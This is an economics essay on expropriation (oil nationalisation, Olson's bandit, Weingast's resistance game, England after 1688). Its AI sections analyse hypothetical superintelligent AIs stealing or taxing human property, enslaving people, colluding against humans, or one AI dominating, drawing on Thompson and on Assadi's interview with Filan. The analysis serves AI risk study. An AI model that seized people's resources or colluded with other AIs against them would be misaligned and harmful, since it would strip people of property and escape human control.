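Nationalisation reduces output somewhat. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin treat it as inefficient in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), and in an earlier summary for the economics site VoxEU they say that past expropriations lowered both output and national income. But a government can gain from a seizure that makes its country poorer. Suppose a foreign company earns 100 a year from an oil field and pays the government 60, while a state company would earn only 70. Seizing the field reduces the country's output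 by 30 a year but raises the government's income from 60 to 70. If the state company could earn only 50, the government would lose by seizing the field.

High prices make seizure more tempting. If the oil price doubles and the contract still fixes the payment at 60, the company earns 200 and a state company would earn 140, so the government would gain 80 a year instead of 10. A contract whose payments rose with the price would remove most of that temptation and keep the more efficient producer. But as Guriev and colleagues explain, the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. When prices are unusually high, the immediate gain from seizure can be worth more to the government than the future benefits of keeping its word.

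A study of oil nationalisations around the world between 1960 and 2006 found that governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak. Both results held in comparisons of the same country at different times, so the pattern doesn't arise merely because oil lies under badly governed countries.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, estimated the size of these effects for 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005. A country's chance of nationalising in a given year rose from about 1% at an average oil price to about 4% at a very high price, three standard deviations above average. The chance fell from 3% in a full autocracy to less than 1% in a full democracy. His figures are only a rough guide to expropriation, because he counts a nationalisation whenever a state sets up a majority-owned oil company,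 even if it takes no one's property.

Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, even though prices were low and its ruler faced fairly strong constraints for a country that wasn't a democracy. Mahdavi attributes this to resentment, because Britain had consistently received more of the profit than Iran. Saudi Arabia's government, which shared profits almost equally with the Americans over the same years, didn't nationalise until 1974. Resentment may also partly explain why governments nationalise more when prices are high, because a boom makes a foreign company's profits more conspicuous. The oil record therefore supports the claim that governments seize more when the immediate gain is large compared with what they give up, but it doesn't show that they act on calculation alone.

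Oil companies have made seizure less attractive by delaying some of the benefits. In FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, the economists Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez examine 3,494 oil and gas sites belonging to seven large Western companies. In countries with weak constraints on rulers, sites that began producing between 1975 and 1999 took about two years longer to reach two-thirds of their 35-year output. Investment and tax payments also came later. A government that seizes such a field early gets little and loses the investment still to come.

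This caution costs the average country with weak institutions about $120 million a year. The delays appeared only after 1968. Until then, companies could rely on the threat of a British, French or American military response to a seizure, so they had no need to delay.

### A superintelligent AI as the ruler

The same reasoning can apply to an AI that holds power. Thompson works through four cases in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (revised June 2026). The AI in these cases wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. It will pay for the zinc only if stealing it would leave the AI worse off.

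If governments can still punish the AI, it will trade rather than steal as long as it believes they would. But punishing a powerful AI could mean cutting off electricity or computing power that people also depend on. If this would harm people more than the theft did, the government will leave the theft unpunished, and an AI that foresees this will steal. A government therefore needs a punishment that hurts the AI but harms people less than the theft did.

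Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory, so an AI that takes too much loses future income. It therefore "skims", taking enough to profit but not enough to drive people away. The threat of moving protects people only if some rival would take less, and Thompson accepts that it fails if the AIs collude.

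If a single AI has no rivals, people can't leave, but they can still produce less. The AI is now in the position of Olson's stationary bandit. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything this period, *s* what it can take in each later period once people have cut back, and *T* what it gets each period if it only taxes. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one period later is worth today. A patient AI has a δ near 1. Taxing for ever is at least as good as stealing when

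*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals taxes owners or takes everything. Suppose *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10. If the AI takes everything, it gets 60 more now than it would by taxing, but 30 less in every later period. It prefers to tax if its discount factor δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

The AI can pass that test while valuing next period's zinc at up to a third less than today's. A period is the time people take to cut production after a theft, so the test is harder to pass when they respond slowly. If they respond within a year, an AI that discounts the future at up to 50% a year will hold back. If they take ten years, its discount rate must be no more than about 4% a year.

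Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can copy itself and has no natural lifespan, but a long life isn't enough to make it patient. If an AI can double its resources every year by investing them, a tonne of zinc today is worth two next year, so the AI's yearly δ is effectively 0.5 however long it expects to exist. With the numbers above, it would steal unless human output was also growing very fast. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon also has a short horizon, like a dictator who expects a coup.

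Some researchers want to build AI systems that care only about the near future, in the hope that such systems won't seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that, by the same reasoning, a short-sighted AI would be the most rapacious kind once in power. That is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against the intended benefit, because an AI that never tries to gain power won't get the chance to plunder.

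A patient monopolist protects people's ability to produce, but could still leave them owning nothing. Thompson accepts that it might enslave people and then feed, treat and educate them because healthy slaves produce more.

In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so future tax gives it no reason to hold back. People can respond by producing only enough to live on until the AI pays in advance for more. Thompson takes this idea from research on traders who dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Let *E* be the AI's payoff from trade, *I* its payoff from leaving people alone, and β its discount factor over the wait between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance if β ≥ *I*/*E*. If trade is worth 50 to it and leaving people alone is worth 40, β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they produce only enough to live on.

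Thompson calls this the bleakest of his scenarios, yet in his payoffs people do better here than under the patient monopolist, because an AI that pays in advance pays the full price. But even if payment in advance protected people's future earnings, they could still lose everything they own today. They can refuse to produce next year's zinc, but they can't withhold a mine, a factory or a house that already exists. The oil companies' delays have the same limit, since they don't protect wells already drilled.

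### If people have nothing to offer

All of Thompson's cases except punishment by governments depend on people producing something the AI wants, and producing less of it after a theft. In the condition above, *s* measures how much the AI could still take later. In the table, *S* stays at 100 and *T* at 40 while *s* increases.

| What the AI can still take each period after a seizure (*s*) | Patience needed for it to tax instead (δ) |
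|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | No δ below 1 is enough |

If seizure leaves later output unchanged, *s* rises to equal *S*, and no degree of patience protects owners. Owners lose protection well before then, as soon as the AI can take as much after a seizure as it would have collected in tax. An AI that could run the mines itself nearly as well as people do would already be past that point. It might raise the tax instead, but a tax of nearly 100% would leave owners with almost nothing.

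Thompson replies that people would still be useful because of comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by buying something from a less able producer if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Suppose an AI could use an hour of computing either to refine 100 kilograms of zinc or to do engineering that it values at $1,000. Each kilogram it refines then costs it $10 worth of engineering. A person who refines 5 kilograms a day saves it $50 a day, even though the AI could do that day's work in three minutes.

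This is correct, but it leaves out the resources the person uses, such as food, housing, energy and land. If the AI could get $80 a day from the resources that keep this person alive, it would gain $30 a day by taking them and doing without the zinc. Comparative advantage means that two parties can both gain from trade while each keeps what it has, but the weaker party's work may still be worth less than the resources that support that party. The person's work also loses value as computing gets cheaper. If the AI had so many computers that another hour of engineering was worth only $100 to it, the same day's zinc would save it $5.

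Olson argues that hunting and gathering peoples had little reason to keep slaves because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. Slavery became common in farming societies, where a captive's surplus was larger. A powerful AI's encompassing interest would also depend on people producing more than it takes to support and guard them, and economics doesn't guarantee that they will continue to do so.

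Thompson also considers an AI that needs no human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that if it harmed people, for instance by polluting, they might be able to pay it to stop. But people can only pay it with something it wants. If it wants land, metals or energy, it can take them directly, and it loses nothing when the former owners stop working. Payment would work only if people can make something that the AI can't get more easily by itself.

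The risk of losing output protects owners less than it protects workers. A rentier, someone who lives on income from assets rather than work, can lose a mine without the mine producing any less. If machines did all the work, as Trammell and Patel suppose, nearly every human owner would be a rentier. An AI with the power to take their property would lose no output by doing so, unless it relied on their savings to pay for new machines. Something else would have to protect them, such as other owners' fear of losing their own property next.

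## Why taking from one group worries the others

When the state takes a farm without paying for it, the neighbours can no longer assume that officials and everyone else will keep treating ownership as the rule that decides who gets what. Such a rule is a focal point, something people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock because each expects the other to go there, even if neither has any other reason to choose it.

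Assadi thinks property is secure mainly because it is a focal point. An unpunished breach makes the next one more likely, so owners have a reason to defend the rule even when it protects someone else's property. Taking some people's property also hurts owners who never lose any, because people who fear they could be next work and invest less, which leaves everyone with less to buy.

### A ruler who robs one group at a time

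Fear of being next protects a victim only if other owners act on it. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated this as a coordination problem among citizens. In his game, a ruler can rob either or both of two groups, A and B, and a robbery fails only if both groups resist it. A group that resists loses something whether or not the resistance works.

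*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to the game. When the ruler robs a group, the victim loses 6, the ruler gains 3, and the other 3 is destroyed. The ruler can give 1 of the 3 it gained to the other group as a bribe for standing by.

If the ruler and the two groups play only once, the ruler robs A and bribes B. If B helped A resist, it would lose the bribe and suffer the harm that comes with resisting, so it does nothing. A knows this and doesn't resist either.

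Repetition makes it possible for A and B to protect each other. Suppose resisting costs 1. By standing by, B gains 2 this round, the bribe plus the saved cost. But suppose both groups also expect that once either has stood by, neither will ever resist again, and the ruler will rob both of them in every later round. B then loses 6 a round from the next round on. With a discount factor of δ, B does better to resist if

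6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

which means that δ must be at least 1/4. A ruler who expects this resistance robs nobody.

Standing by is just as stable when the game repeats. If B expects the ruler to keep robbing only A, and doesn't expect A ever to return a favour, B would lose something by resisting and gain nothing. A can't win alone, so the ruler robs A for ever. Whether B has reason to fear being next therefore depends on what everyone expects, and either set of expectations can sustain itself.

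A written constitution can help people coordinate resistance by defining what counts as a breach. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that a constitution must create such focal points to last. Without a clear definition of a breach, B can dismiss A's loss as a tax or a punishment.

Cason and Mui had students play the game for money, and standing by was much more common than resisting. When players met new partners each round and couldn't communicate, rulers robbed someone 92.5% of the time. Keeping the same three players together for fifty rounds reduced this to 67.4%. When the two citizens could also privately signal to each other whether they intended to resist, and nothing else, it fell below 45%. The bystander's signal mattered most. Both citizens resisted in 48% to 70% of cases where both had signalled that they would, but in no more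 than 4% where the bystander hadn't.

The rulers also learned to punish bystanders who helped. In nine of the games that had eight rounds and persistent robbery, the bribed bystander resisted alone in the first round. The ruler then targeted that bystander in eight of those nine games. Fear of being next now gave bystanders a reason not to resist. They resisted 30.2% of the time when the experimenters hid which citizen had resisted, and 12.8% when they didn't.

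Few rulers tried to rob both citizens at once. Many of those attempts came in the first ten rounds, when the citizens defeated 69% of them. After that, over 95% of robberies had a single victim. This resembles the historical record, in which most owners have been fairly safe and minorities much less so. The exact rates shouldn't carry much weight, since Cason and Mui chose payoffs that made robbery tempting and the players were students playing for modest sums, typically US$25 to US$40 at the American university. But the results don't seem limited to individuals. When Cason and Mui gave each role to a group in a later experiment, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), they found the same rates of robbery and resistance.

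### What the other states would risk by robbing Alaska

How much fear would it take to protect Alaska? Suppose an owner has wealth *W*, which yields *rW* a year for ever, where *r* is the rate at which the owner discounts the future. If seizing Alaska's wealth adds a yearly chance *q* that the owner will lose everything, that income is now worth only *rW*/(*r* + *q*), because a constant risk of losing an income lowers its value just as a higher discount rate would. The seizure has cost the owner

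*W* − *rW*/(*r* + *q*) = *Wq*/(*r* + *q*)

and it pays only if the owner's share of the loot is larger than this.

American households were worth roughly $180 trillion in late 2025. Their net worth then rose by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve data in Yicai's *美国第二季度家庭净资产创纪录环比增加12.803万亿美元* (2026). Take $190 trillion as a round figure for the other states' wealth, $1 trillion for Alaska's, and 4% for *r*. The seizure then stops paying once *q* reaches about 1 in 4,700 a year. (With $170 trillion, it would be about 1 in 4,200.)

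Each of the forty-nine states would face roughly that risk if the group took another member's wealth about once a century. They have never done this, so doing it once would probably raise the perceived risk by more than that. Lost output could also cancel the gain. At a 4% discount rate, $1 trillion is worth $40 billion a year forever, or about 0.13% of US output.

The required *q* is higher if people expect the danger to pass. If the extra risk lasted only ten years, it would have to be about 1 in 1,500 a year.

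The *q* needed to make seizure a bad deal is higher still for people who own little. Shared equally, Alaska's wealth would give every American outside the state about $2,900. Their average wealth is about $560,000, so for someone with that much, seizure pays unless *q* is at least about 1 in 190. But Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports that the bottom half of households hold only 2.3% of the total, or about $26,000 a person. For them, seizure pays unless *q* is at least about 1 in 9. Someone with less than $2,900 gains however large *q* is, because fear for your property can't cost you more than you own. Such people might still worry about their jobs, which the formula leaves out.

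### What general seizure cost Russia

Assadi's main evidence of what happens when a government stops respecting property altogether is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain and banned private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%.

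Economic historians give similar figures. Alec Nove put the output of large-scale industry in 1921 at 21% of its 1913 level, and farm output at 60%. Petrograd lost about two-thirds of its people between 1917 and 1920, and Moscow nearly half, as hungry workers left for the villages.

Seizure didn't cause all of this. Nove's comparison begins before the First World War, and Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison estimate that income per head had already fallen by about a fifth by 1917. By 1919 it was less than half its 1913 level, so most of the collapse came after the Bolsheviks took power, but so did the civil war. For long periods the Bolsheviks were cut off from the coal of the Donbas, the oil of Baku and the grain of Ukraine, and factories without fuel would have closed no matter who owned them. A severe drought also ruined the harvest of 1921.

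Requisitioning itself also did damage. Officials were supposed to take whatever a household grew beyond its needs, which amounts to a 100% tax on the surplus, and many peasants responded by sowing less. Lenin replaced requisitioning with a fixed tax in kind in March 1921 and soon allowed private trade again. Farming recovered within a few years, but the main fighting had ended only a few months before the change, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from secure property and how much from peace.

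Nobody can say how much of the 80% fall in industrial output under War Communism was due to seizure, because there was also a civil war. Stalin's collectivisation is better evidence because it took place in peacetime. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the numbers of cattle and horses fell by roughly half between 1928 and 1933. Millions of people starved. General seizure can therefore be ruinous even without a war.

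These disasters explain why a government would hesitate to take everyone's property. They don't explain nearly as well why it would hesitate to take property only in Alaska, because other Americans might go on working normally if they were sure the seizures would stop there.

### When everyone else feels safe

Other owners will feel safe if a clear line separates them from the victims and they trust the government not to move it. Then *q* is close to zero, and even a small gain can make the seizure worthwhile. When the Supreme Court ruled against the Tee-Hit-Tons, a homeowner in Ohio had nothing to fear, because the homeowner's title came from a deed rather than long occupation.

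Alaska's border is also clear, but it wouldn't reassure people in the same way. Every state has a border, so a precedent that forty-nine states may rob the fiftieth could be used against any of them. Other people's worry depends on whether they could later be chosen as victims for the same reason.

For most of a century, white Americans relied on a safer kind of dividing line between groups. Mittal and Weingast (2013) judge in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, apart from the conflict over slavery. That means officials had their own reasons to respect the constitution's limits. Meanwhile, slaveholders could take everything a slave produced without making free white farmers fear for their own harvests. After the Civil War, they write, self-enforcing democracy returned "for white males".

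Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote the poem that begins "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi draws the lesson that you protect yourself by defending other people's rights.

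The example also supports the opposite conclusion, that taking from one group need not worry the others. Niemöller did nothing while he trusted that the persecution would stay limited to other groups, and acted only when it began to threaten people he knew. Most other German owners never had that experience, and some bought their Jewish neighbours' shops cheaply, which corresponds to accepting the bribe in Weingast's game.

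### Whether AI systems would fear a precedent

Suppose that AI systems hold the power, and that people own property but no longer do any useful work. Assadi argues that the AIs would still not take people's property, because doing so would weaken a rule that protects the AIs' own property.

Assadi doesn't think the rule depends on human instincts. In hunter-gatherer bands, a skilled hunter usually has to share his kill, and the others may ridicule, shun or murder him if he keeps refusing. Assadi infers that large societies adopted strong property rights because they needed them to coordinate. If so, AIs with nonhuman goals might need them too.

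The table uses the Alaska formula to calculate the added yearly risk that would deter AIs from taking people's wealth. It assumes that AIs own all the wealth that people don't, and would divide people's wealth among themselves in proportion to what they already have. It includes a discount rate of 50% because an AI that can multiply its resources quickly may value the distant future very little.

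| People's share of all wealth | Risk needed if AIs discount at 4% a year | Risk needed if AIs discount at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | No risk is enough | No risk is enough |
| 30% | 1 in 33 | 3 in 8 |
| 10% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 16 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,450 | 1 in 196 |

Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, and by then even a slight fear of losing it could be enough to deter them from taking people's property. But the fear would deter them least while people still own most things and AIs have little to lose. If AIs gained the power to take property that early, something else would have to restrain them, perhaps a continuing need for people's work.

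Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, doubted that *q* would rise much for AIs. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from least to most capable. The A systems see B and C rob people and wonder whether they are next. Filan's answer is that the A systems do useful work and people don't, so the more capable AIs can cut off the unproductive without threatening anyone productive.

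Assadi replied that better AIs will eventually replace the A systems, leaving them with savings but no job, like the people before them. If AIs had by then set a precedent for robbing those who are no longer useful, every AI that expected to become obsolete would have reason to regret it. Filan accepted that this could work as long as AI keeps improving and the AIs know it.

That reply is only partly convincing, because it assumes an AI will still have property to lose when it retires. An AI that wants paperclips could spend its wages on paperclips as it earns them. It could also leave its wealth to a successor built to share its goals, or take upgrades and never become obsolete. Assadi asks why people couldn't take upgrades too. Filan answers that engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas brains didn't evolve that way.

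Some AIs might also be so capable that nothing will ever replace them. Assadi suggests that weaker AIs could restrain them with a kind of general strike, demanding higher wages once the weaker AIs felt unsafe. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could destroy the strikers and run copies of themselves on the strikers' computers. Assadi replied that the strikers could wreck the computers first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap AIs for repetitive work. The strike is the better of the two arguments for sparing people, since it doesn't require the strongest AIs to fear for themselves. But weaker AIs will strike only if they see the robbery of people as a threat to AIs.

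People's treatment of animals is some evidence about how strongly precedent motivates anyone. Filan observed that people don't try to protect themselves from powerful AIs by setting a precedent of sparing pigs. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about such a precedent, while AIs will always know that more capable AIs are coming. He also thinks that animals are a poor comparison because they can't understand a trade or respect a rule in return. But Filan believes that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk, who have certainly thought about more capable AIs.

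Assadi names three circumstances in which AIs would have no use for a rule that also protects people: one AI dominates, AIs coordinate almost perfectly, or they settle on property rights for AIs only.

### If one AI dominates

Assadi accepts that his argument fails for an AI that can do everything it needs by itself, because such an AI relies on nobody who would be alarmed if it took people's property. This possibility accounts for much of the 5% to 10% risk of human extinction or enslavement that he thinks would remain even if people followed his advice.

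Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more chips, at 5% to 10%. He starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If that number is above one, progress accelerates, and if it is below one, progress slows down. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that the recent number is above one. He lowers his estimate because past progress also relied on more computing power and more data from people, and an AI improving itself very quickly wouldn't get much more of either.

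That reduction is a judgement, and Assadi calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy. He also argues that AIs will join the economy gradually because their skills are so uneven. In his examples, AIs at the turn of 2026 could solve olympiad mathematics but struggled to book a flight. Gaps like that can close within a year or two, which may be too little time for AIs to start depending on human property law.

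### If AIs coordinate well

AIs that could reliably agree on who gets what would not need a general rule of property to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that they will be able to, because even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide information or can't commit to keeping a promise. Showing each other their code wouldn't solve these problems, since neural networks are hard to interpret even with full access. The AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it.

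These are good reasons to doubt perfect coordination, but robbing people might not require it. AIs would only need to agree to rob people and leave one another alone. Slaveholding societies kept agreements like that for generations with ordinary human abilities. Copies of one model might not even need an agreement if they all wanted the same outcome and didn't care which copy brought it about. Millions of AIs could then amount to only a handful of independent parties.

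One worry is that AIs might exclude anyone much worse at coordinating. Assadi replies that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he couldn't understand how the company works. But police and courts protect the ice cream seller, and Amazon doesn't control them, so the comparison would be closer if Amazon ran the police.

Too much coordination lets AIs rob people together, but Filan raised the opposite danger, that AIs might coordinate too badly to protect the rule. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of robbing people even though it would be unwise. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one does so is about 39%, and with 500 it is about 92%. Once one has done it, the others have less of a rule left to protect, which may start a chain reaction. Assadi agreed that this was worrying, though he thought AIs might police one another to prevent it.

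### If AIs protect only AIs

Assadi's point about obsolescence answers Filan's distinction between the useful and the useless, because a useful AI can become useless. But it doesn't answer a distinction between AIs and people, because an obsolete AI is still an AI. A rule that protected all AIs, working or retired, would give them no reason to worry about what happened to people. Of Assadi's three conditions, this one seems the most likely to fail.

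Assadi replies that most natural divisions never lead to war, and that future conflicts may set mixed groups of people and AIs against other mixed groups. He also finds that most leading AI models have values much closer to his own than the average person does. He expects dividing along the line between people and AIs to become more tempting if people give AIs no rights, since slave revolts have often ended in the indiscriminate killing of free people.

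But AIs could draw this line without a war or any hatred of people. They would only need to expect other AIs to stand by in return for a share of people's wealth, as B does in Weingast's game. Digital copies of human minds, if anyone manages to make them, could blur the line, because an AI might then be unsure which side it was on.

Shared ownership might also blur the line between people and AIs. If both held shares in the same companies, seizing the companies would hurt both, but a government could take only the AIs' shares. Jewish Germans owned shares, bank deposits and businesses alongside everyone else, so in April 1938 the government ordered them to register their property if it was worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks in total. Officials later used the declarations to take it. Banks and brokerages today already keep similar records of their customers' wealth.

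## How courts, legislatures and police protect owners

Owners need protection from each other and from the state, and a state strong enough to protect them from each other is also strong enough to take their property. Knutsen (2007) observes in *Democracy and Property Rights* that hardly anyone disputes the value of the state's protection. In any society larger than a band of hunter-gatherers, some government protects property better than none. People disagree about what restrains the government from taking property itself.

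A ruler would often gain if people believed his promise to leave property alone, because they would build and invest more. But once they have built, he may gain by breaking the promise. They can foresee this, so they don't believe him, and both sides end up poorer. Economists call this a commitment problem.

Loans to kings are a simple example. Suppose a king owes 110, and being able to borrow again is worth 15 to him in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, he does better to repay if

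15δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 110

which means that δ must be at least 0.88. A king at peace may be that patient. A king who could lose his throne in this year's war isn't, and war is when kings owe the most. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, conclude that a ruler's wish to keep a good name was seldom enough to protect lenders. It also failed when a ruler found someone else to borrow from. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the country's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate there on a larger scale.

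### Making the promise expensive to break

A ruler who has to ask a legislature for money every year can't easily rob the people it represents, provided he has no other income. In the 1630s Charles I collected new customs duties without Parliament's consent, and they brought in almost enough for him to govern without calling Parliament.

Courts can rule against a king if he can't dismiss the judges or stop their pay. The early Stuart kings could do both. The common-law courts had declared the Crown's sale of monopolies illegal in 1601, and Parliament prohibited it in 1624, but the Crown evaded both decisions. The kings dismissed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against them. The Star Chamber, a court under royal control, could reverse some judgments that went against the king.

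A rule that the state must pay full value for what it takes removes most of the profit from taking. Suppose a government wants land worth 100 to its owner. If a road there would be worth 130 to the public, the government can pay the owner 100 and the public still gains 30. If a minister wants the land for a friend who would get only 80 out of it, the seizure loses 20. The minister may not mind, since taxpayers pay and his friend gets the land, so the rule works best where voters or a legislature watch spending. Someone also has to decide what counts as property, and the Tee-Hit-Tons received nothing for their timber because the judges decided that they had never owned it.

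Public debt is safer when the people who hold it also have votes in the legislature. A member who holds 2% of the debt and pays 1% of the taxes would lose twice as much from a default as he would save in taxes. This gives him a reason to protect the debt, but not necessarily other kinds of property, such as farms.

### England after 1688

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, William of Orange invaded England at the invitation of some leading politicians, and James II fled. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary, on terms that put several of these devices in place. North and Weingast argue that this made the government's promises believable for the first time.

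Their evidence is how the Crown treated its lenders. In 1617 James I made London lend him nearly £100,000 for a year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders didn't get their money back until 1628.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, only Parliament could authorise new taxes, and it could audit how the Crown spent them. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 a group of lenders became the Bank of England, which handled the government's loans and couldn't lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. The government then borrowed far more, at lower interest rates.

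| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | about £1 million | 6% to 30%, for small short-term loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 8% to 14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% |

If lenders wanted 3% on a risk-free loan and expected to get nothing back after a default, a rate of 14% would mean they saw about a one in ten chance of default each year. By the 1730s they apparently saw almost no chance of default.

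The timing fits the theory poorly, though, because William's government was paying 14% interest in 1693, five years after the Revolution and in the middle of a war, and the rate took about four more decades to fall to 3%. *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites later studies in which interest rates kept moving with the rise and fall of political parties until 1740. This suggests lenders relied partly on who controlled Parliament, not only on the constitution.

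Parliament itself could also have started seizing people's property. North and Weingast think it didn't because several parties had to agree. The Crown proposed spending, the Commons granted the money and the Lords assented. But as the LessWrong essay points out, the Bill of Rights of 1689 neither limited Parliament's power to confiscate property nor required it to pay compensation.

### Whether English property was already safe

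The economic historian Gregory Clark (1996) tested whether ordinary owners' property had become safer. Buyers pay less for land they might lose, so its rent is a higher percentage of its price. Suppose a field brings in £5 a year and buyers want 5% on a safe investment. The field sells for £100 if it is safe, but for 5/(0.05 + 0.02), or about £71, if there is a 2% risk of seizure each year. A revolution that removed such a risk would have raised land prices by 40%.

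Clark found no link between political events in the seventeenth century and the returns on land, houses, private bonds and other assets that charities held between 1540 and 1837. He concluded that "nothing special happened in 1688" for most private investors. Gary Cox's chapter *Property Rights* (2016) cites both this finding and Stephen Quinn's study of a London banker's loans, which found that interest rates on private debt seem to have risen after the Revolution.

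Clark's test can detect only large risks. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the same field would sell for £98, and a difference of £2 would be easy to miss in records that old. His result is strong evidence that most English owners did not live in fear of the Stuarts, but it does not rule out occasional seizures from a few people.

In a later book chapter, *Institutions*, Clark traces secure property in England back much further. The price of farmland relative to farm produce hardly varied from decade to decade between 1200 and 1349, even though kings and barons fought several times. Around Zele in Flanders, by contrast, land had lost more than 80% of its 1550s value by the 1580s, when armies were fighting there over Dutch independence. The comparison shows the effect of keeping armies off farmland more than the effect of courts, because an army can ruin a field without anyone disputing who owns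 it.

Some English property was insecure before 1688. Bottomley, in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*, examines the Court of Wards, through which the Crown took temporary control of land inherited by children. North and Weingast say the Crown often took the full value of such estates. But the court stopped doing this in 1646, during the Civil War, so the Revolution of 1688 did not end the practice.

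Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, judges that property was fairly secure for the wealthy from the thirteenth century, but that most people's legal rights were still insecure during the Industrial Revolution. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, also find that secure property did not suddenly appear in 1688. Hodgson cites them among scholars who think a Parliament that met more often was a greater risk to property.

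A narrower version of the thesis survives this criticism. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argues that the Stuarts had mainly failed to respect Parliament's rights, not private owners' rights, and that the Revolution fixed this by making the king's income temporary. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which only about £0.7 million was permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.2 million within a year. Discounted at 10%, the threatened loss was worth £2.0 million, or 69% of their yearly income. The same calculation gives 7% for James II.

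Parliament was then much more willing to grant taxes. Receipts averaged £1.53 million between 1665 and 1685, and had tripled by 1700. It also became illegal to keep a standing army without Parliament's consent, so a king who wanted to crush Parliament would have had to break the law early, while his opponents still had time to organise.

So the Revolution made lending to the state safer and taxes much heavier, but most landowners' titles had already been fairly safe. It did make a difference to people who wanted to rearrange property. Richardson and Bogart's *Institutional Adaptability and Economic Development* (2008) describes how Parliament became a forum, from about 1700, where landholders and communities could reorganise old rights in land. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* argues that the Revolution let England modernise its property rights by giving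 landowners control of the country.

This helped the economy but left some people less secure. In the early eighteenth century about a quarter of England's arable land was common land, where villagers shared rights to pasture, water or wood. Parliament later passed thousands of enclosure acts that ended these rights. It protected the owners it represented, but people who had used a common by custom, without a legal title, often got nothing.

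### Why an elite might share its rights

England's landowners had to force concessions from a king, but *Why do elites extend property rights* (Langtry, 2024) models a ruling elite that gives property rights to more people without being threatened or giving up power.

In the model, *N* people live in a country and *E* of them form the elite. Only the elite have property rights. First they decide whether to admit more members. Then everyone decides how much effort to put into producing goods. Finally the elite take what the excluded people have, and either divide it among themselves or spend it on public goods, such as roads, that benefit everyone.

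An elite of *E* people in a population of *N* can take the *R* that each excluded person has. If they divide the loot among themselves, each member gets (*N* − *E*)*R*/*E*. If they spend it on public goods, each gets a benefit of (*N* − *E*)*RG*, where *G* measures how much one person benefits from each unit spent. The elite therefore prefer public goods when *E* is at least 1/*G*. A larger elite has to split the loot more ways, but a road is just as useful to each member however many others use it.

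Suppose *N* is 100 and *G* is 0.05, so that the elite need 20 members before they prefer public goods. An elite of 10 will divide the loot. The other 90 people know this and produce nothing, so the elite can take only their raw materials, worth 1 per person, and each member of the elite gets 9. If the elite admit 10 more people, the remaining 80 can expect public goods and have a reason to work. If each of the 80 then has 3, every member of the elite gets 80 × 3 × 0.05 = 12, so the original members gain by sharing their rights.

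In this model, property rights never reach everyone, because the elite would lose by admitting more than 20 members and leaving themselves fewer people to take from. The remaining 80 people get roads, but the elite pay for the roads by taking everything those people have.

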